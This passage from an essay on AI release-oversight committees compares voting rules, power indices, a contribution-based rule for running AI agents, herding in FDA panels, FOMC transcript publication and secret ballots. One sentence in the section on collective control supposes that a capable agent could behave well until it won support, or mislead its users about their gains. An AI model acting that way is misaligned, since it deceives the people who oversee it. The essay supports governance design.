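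Population is another common basis for weights, but the best formula depends on how alike people within a country are. If citizens' opinions are independent, the traditional advice is to give each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population. A country of 100 million would have ten times the weight of a country of one million. Maaser and Napel find that a linear rule, which would give the larger country about 100 times the power, does better when events affect everyone in one country together. A model failing dangerously in only one language might be such an event.

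To set up separate chambers, a committee only has to decide which members belong together, without measuring their stakes precisely. In the example, the four who gain could form one chamber and the three who lose another. A release would then need three of the four votes in the first chamber and two of the three in the second. It would fail because nobody in the second chamber would vote for it.

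This protects the three as a group much as a veto protects a single harmed member, but an outsider trying to block a release would have to win over two people instead of one. The arrangement also pools evidence reasonably well. If members share an aim and have the same accuracy and cost ratio as in the seven-member example, it holds back 49 per cent of safe models and releases 1.8 per cent of unsafe ones. The expected loss is 0.43, which is between the losses for five-vote and six-vote thresholds.

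### When weights and power differ

Members' weights can be a poor guide to their influence. Suppose three governments have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and approving a release takes 51. The first government can pass a release with either of the others, but they have only 50 votes together, so it has a veto. The government with 49 votes therefore has the same power as the government with one.

Two common measures confirm this. The Banzhaf index counts how often a member can turn a winning group into a losing one by leaving. The first government can do this in three groups and the others in one each, so their shares of power are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that a member's arrival gives a group enough votes when members join in random order. By this measure, the first government has two-thirds of the power and each of the others has a sixth.

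Small changes in weight can have large effects. If the first government gives one vote to the third, the weights become 49, 49 and 2. Any two governments can then pass a release, so the first loses its veto and all three have equal power.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise that a member with one vote who faces three members with two votes each can never affect the result. They still think that weights, rather than power, should be proportional to stakes. That makes sense if the weights match the members' stakes in the decision. The three other members can't split evenly, so the stakes on their two sides differ by at least two, and her stake of one should not outweigh that. But a charter that fixes these weights for every decision leaves the same member powerless even when she has the most to lose.

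Weighting votes by stakes can also waste evidence. Suppose the three members with $100,000 at stake have five votes each, the other four have one each, and winning takes ten of the 19 votes. Any two of the three can then win, and the other four can never change the result, so the committee ignores their tests. If all seven members in fact share an aim and report their evidence honestly, the committee's expected loss is 2.27, compared with 1.32 for a simple majority with equal votes.

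### Recent models of collective control of AI

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, by Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), looks for decisions about building and using an AI system that the people affected could vote on, from whether to build it at all to its training data and its release. The paper is conceptual and doesn't recommend a particular voting rule. It shows how to adapt standard tests of voting rules to an AI system, such as the test that nobody should do worse by stating her preferences, and suggests counting how often a system fails each one. Another standard test is that a rule should treat everyone alike. The researchers doubt that this suits AI, because a system may affect some people much more than others. They think that people should decide democratically how much weight each person's vote gets, perhaps through a council with expert advice. For safety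 thresholds that a system must meet before release, they suggest taking the median of people's answers. A committee could do the same with levels of access.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose an actual rule, for AI agents already in use. People who benefit from an agent pay to keep it running, and people it harms pay to stop it. They pay in a special governance currency that the agent cannot hold. For each side, the rule adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total:

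support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … )².

The agent may start only if it is within independently certified safety limits and support for it reaches a minimum and exceeds opposition by a set margin. It can continue with a smaller margin. Approval is a signed licence that lets the chips run the agent for a limited amount of computation, so the agent stops when the licence runs out.

Under this formula, many small payments count for more than one large payment of the same total. Five supporters who pay 4 each have a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who pays 36 has an opposition of 36. The agent runs even though the objector paid more than the five supporters combined. Chandra and colleagues prove that, in the equilibrium they select, the agent runs exactly when its potential support, measured this way, meets the minimum and exceeds the potential opposition by the margin.

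The proof assumes that people know one another's stakes and are willing to contribute up to their own true stakes. The second assumption comes from earlier work on crowdfunding and is not proved for the new rule. Every contributor must also be a verified, distinct person. If the objector in the example could pose as nine people paying 4 each, her side's support would jump from 36 to 324.

Because the rule rewards broad support as well as large stakes, it can override someone with a great deal to lose. In the seven-member example, if everyone contributes her full stake in thousands of dollars, the four supporters have a support of 320 and the three opponents have 900, so the agent doesn't run. But if the whole loss of $300,000 falls on one person, her support is only 300, and the four can outvote her if the required margin is 20 or less. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights would stop the agent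 in both cases. Chandra and colleagues have the company post a bond to compensate objectors who can show that the agent harmed them. That helps only if someone trustworthy can verify the harm and the bond is large enough to cover it.

They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the model because they think safety limits should take priority over any market in those cases. The rule might therefore suit an agent that people can switch off, such as one that allocates a city's electricity, but not a decision to publish a model's weights. They also leave open what happens if the agent influences the people who vote on it. A capable agent could behave well until it had won broad support, or persuade its users that they had more to gain from it than they did.

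## Open, secret and sequential ballots

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that all seven members vote at the same time and that nobody rewards or punishes them afterwards. If members vote aloud in turn, later members hear the earlier votes and may follow them. If outsiders learn who voted which way, members may vote to look competent or to keep their jobs. Either change can lead to very different decisions under the same approval threshold.

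### Going round the table

Suppose the members vote aloud in turn, and each wants her vote to be correct. Each member votes for release if she judges, from her own tests and the votes she has heard, that the model is more likely to be safe than unsafe. If she judges the two equally likely, she goes by her own tests.

The first two members vote according to their own tests, because a single earlier vote can at most cancel out the second member's tests. If both vote for release, the odds that the model is safe are 5.4 to 1 before the third member considers her tests. A warning from her tests would lower the odds only to 2.3 to 1, so she votes for release whatever they show. The fourth member learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position, as is each member after that. All seven vote for release based on two sets of tests, a pattern economists call herding.

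A unanimous vote reached in this way gives odds of 5.4 to 1, compared with 377 to 1 if everyone had voted at once. The table compares expected losses at a cost ratio of 20. In the middle column, each member is equally likely to be a follower, who takes all earlier votes at face value, or someone who votes according to their own test.

| Votes needed | All vote at once | In turn, half follow | In turn, all follow |
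|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 1.74 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.46 | 1.06 | 1.55 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |

With a threshold of six, the committee releases 0.4 per cent of unsafe models if everyone votes at the same time, 4.6 per cent if half the members follow earlier votes, and 12.8 per cent if all do. Following earlier votes weakens high thresholds most, as did having all seven members read the same misleading report.

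Whoever decides the voting order also gains power. If two members who always favour release vote first, and the other five follow them without suspecting their bias, the committee approves every model unanimously.

The herding in the table arises because members want to be right individually. Members who cared only about the committee's decision would have no need to follow those who voted before them, because with a threshold of six, honest voting is stable for them in any voting order, as explained earlier.

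### Drug committees before and after 2007

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drug applications. Until July 2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew, the first member the chair called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

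Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously and given their names and reasons only after the vote closes. FDA's *New Steps to Improve Advisory Committee Processes* announced the draft guidance on voting procedures that November.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to measure herding in 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions under the old procedure and 29 per cent under the new one. That drop alone doesn't prove herding, since the drugs may have changed too, so the economists fitted a model in which each member has private evidence and may also take account of earlier votes. The simultaneous votes help to show how accurate and cautious members are when they can't follow anyone, and the order of the sequential votes shows how much members followed each other.

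They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9 per cent of sequential votes differed from how the member would have voted on her own evidence. In a simulation with even prior odds, this still raised the share of unanimous votes from 9 to 25 per cent. Temporary members were more likely to be followers than regular ones (55 against 38 per cent). If an AI committee must vote in turn, this is a reason to let a guest expert vote before the regular members.

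Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. A member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes and reasons has less need to question them beforehand. If everyone votes at once, the discussion is her only chance to learn what they know. Chan and Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured the breadth of each discussion by how much its words varied in meaning.

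| | Before August 2007 | From August 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| Share of spoken questions addressed to a voting member by name | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Drugs later off the market for safety or efficacy reasons | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Drugs that later received their first boxed warning | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |

The last two rows cover new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the agency's most serious safety warning. After the change, discussions were broader and speaking time was more equal. Chan and Markou attribute slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussions. Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the discussion, so its estimate of herding may include some of this effect.

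The results for drug safety are promising but less certain. Committees recommended about the same share of drugs as before, so greater strictness alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But withdrawals were too rare to rule out chance. After the researchers adjusted for how long each drug had been on sale, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The change also affected every committee at once, which left no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during the same period.

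One smaller study points the other way. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined votes by a panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who voted later were more likely to be in the minority. But it excluded unanimous votes, where herding would be strongest.

Like an AI oversight committee, these committees judge a new product under uncertainty, usually from evidence that its maker supplied, and answer yes-or-no questions. But they have about 13 voting members on average, many of them temporary, and they only advise. Chan and Markou caution that members of permanent committees inside an organisation may vote more strategically and may also face worse consequences for disagreeing, which would make a good voting procedure more valuable. The case for simultaneous voting therefore seems fairly strong for AI committees too, particularly since the change is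 very easy to make.

### Voting to look competent

Members can herd without an outside audience, but they may also care what the public, a future employer or their colleagues think of their judgement. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models members who want to make a good decision and to appear well informed. Disagreement embarrasses such a committee, because if two experts read the evidence in opposite ways, at least one must be wrong. Members therefore agree in public even if they disagreed in private.

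Visser and Swank also find that concern for reputation makes the less expected decision more attractive to committee members. If everybody expected a model to be unsafe and the committee released it anyway, outsiders would assume that the members had strong evidence and agreed on it. The release would make the members look well informed, even if their evidence was mixed.

*Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) compares public and secret votes when members care about their careers. When votes are secret, members go along with the bias built into the voting rule. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often, which makes the rule even more conservative than its threshold suggests. A six-vote threshold for release might then work more like unanimity if votes are secret. If release were the default and holding required a supermajority, secrecy would favour release instead.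 Levy also finds that secret voting may lead to better decisions than public voting if the committee adjusts its voting rule to suit.

Publishing members' votes could make an AI committee more cautious if outsiders mainly punish visible harm. Suppose a member's tests find no problems, leaving a 70 per cent chance that the model is safe and a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe. She thinks her vote is unlikely to change the outcome, so she votes to minimise the blame she can expect. She will vote to hold if the blame for supporting an unsafe model is more than 2.3 times the blame for opposing a safe one.

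The ratio could easily be much higher, because if the committee holds back the model, nobody may ever find out that it was safe. Similarly, Chan and Markou couldn't observe how rejected drugs would have performed. If all seven members vote to avoid blame in this way, the committee will release nothing, whatever the threshold.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s, but most members believed no verbatim record survived. In October 1993, they learned that typed transcripts were in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before they expected the public to read the transcripts with what they said afterward.

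*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that the change made members less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. In a summary for VoxEU, Meade and Stasavage also describe a shift from frequent interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks to prepared statements.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, measured the shift for the 19 members in office at the time, comparing the four years before it with the four years after. In the part of the meeting about setting interest rates, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members also cited 45 per cent more numbers.

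Such averages could reflect the state of the economy, or the light editing of transcripts that the Federal Reserve began after 1993. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the Federal Reserve. Newer members have less established reputations, so publicity should affect them more.

Newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance. They spoke up less often and used less dissenting language in the later policy discussion, where they had to react to the chair's proposal. Publicity seems to have made them work harder to prepare but also conform more during the meeting.

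The researchers then measured whose topics colleagues later took up, and found that newer members had become more influential. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But this measure of influence on the discussion does not show whether the interest-rate decisions improved.

Publication can also move the real debate out of the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members who must publish transcripts will meet informally beforehand. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who said the chair used to visit the other governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. They doubt that this explains their results, which are stronger for the regional bank presidents, who mostly work far from the chair.

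Like an AI oversight committee, the FOMC is permanent and makes binding decisions, and its members have careers to protect. But it already published its members' votes before 1993, so the change that year is evidence about publishing discussions rather than votes. Its members also do not work for a company whose product they are judging.

### What a secret ballot protects and hides

A company can reward or punish an individual vote only if it can find out how the member voted. Suppose three of the seven members work for the developer and would vote honestly if they weren't afraid of losing their jobs. Under an open ballot with a threshold of six, all three always vote for release, and the expected loss is 1.01. If a secret ballot frees them to report their evidence, the loss falls to 0.37.

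The developer can still reward the whole committee for a release, but this gives each member a much weaker incentive. If the threshold is six and the others vote honestly, a member with a warning who switches her vote to release changes the outcome only about 10 per cent of the time. A promise of $100,000 if the model is released is therefore worth about as much to her as $10,000 for the vote itself.

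Announcing the count of a secret ballot can also show the developer how each member voted, because the vote may be unanimous. In the seven-member example, all seven members vote to hold about 8 per cent of unsafe models. The committee can keep individual votes secret by announcing only whether the motion reached six votes.

If the three members support release out of loyalty rather than fear, a secret ballot only prevents outsiders from detecting the pattern. An honest member in the example votes for release on half of all models, so her chance of doing so ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. Even if nine in ten models were safe, that chance would be under 2 per cent. Ten decisions with published votes might therefore be enough to raise serious suspicion.

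Published votes can also clear committee members of suspected bias. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* compared FDA committee members' votes with their financial ties to drug companies and found little significant evidence that they voted in their own financial interest. Excluding members with such ties led to a sharp drop in average expertise. Researchers could not have checked this if the votes had been secret.

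It also matters who can see the votes. OpenAI's safety committee keeps its proceedings confidential, but colleagues or managers may still learn how a member voted. The worst arrangement is probably one in which the developer can see the votes but the public can't, because the developer can then pressure members without outsiders being able to detect the effects.

None of this evidence directly tests a secret ballot. The FDA moved from one kind of public vote to another, and the Federal Reserve changed what it published about its discussions. The claim that secrecy would protect a developer's employees on an AI committee therefore rests on theory.

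### Designs between open and secret

*Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* describes the FDA's current procedure, in which members vote secretly and their votes are then made public. FDA guidance generally rejects fully secret ballots because people should be able to know which expert holds each opinion. The procedure prevents members from following earlier votes, but it doesn't protect an employee from their employer, who can read the votes the same day.

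A delay before publication gives a member more protection, especially if it outlasts her term or her job. But the public then learns that a member was captured only years after she helped release a model. Members also still react to publicity that is years away. Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts changed its discussions, despite the five-year delay.

The committee could also publish the decision and the reasons on both sides immediately, without names, and give the named votes to an outside auditor. The auditor could look for members who always side with the developer, while the developer would have no record of individual votes to act on. The developer must have no say in choosing the auditor. The reasons also need careful editing, because a paragraph about pathogens would identify its author if only one of the seven members is a biologist.

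Members can guard against herding by writing down their judgements before the discussion. Each member could submit her test results and her estimate of the chance that the model is safe. The chair would circulate the results but keep the estimates sealed until after a simultaneous vote. This follows Chan and Markou's advice to share information but not judgements before voting.

Comparing the sealed estimates with the votes would show which members changed their minds, but not why. A member who estimated 30 per cent and then voted for release may have heard a good argument or may have given in to pressure. An auditor who keeps the estimates can ask her privately, whereas a developer who keeps them has one more way to find out who had doubts.
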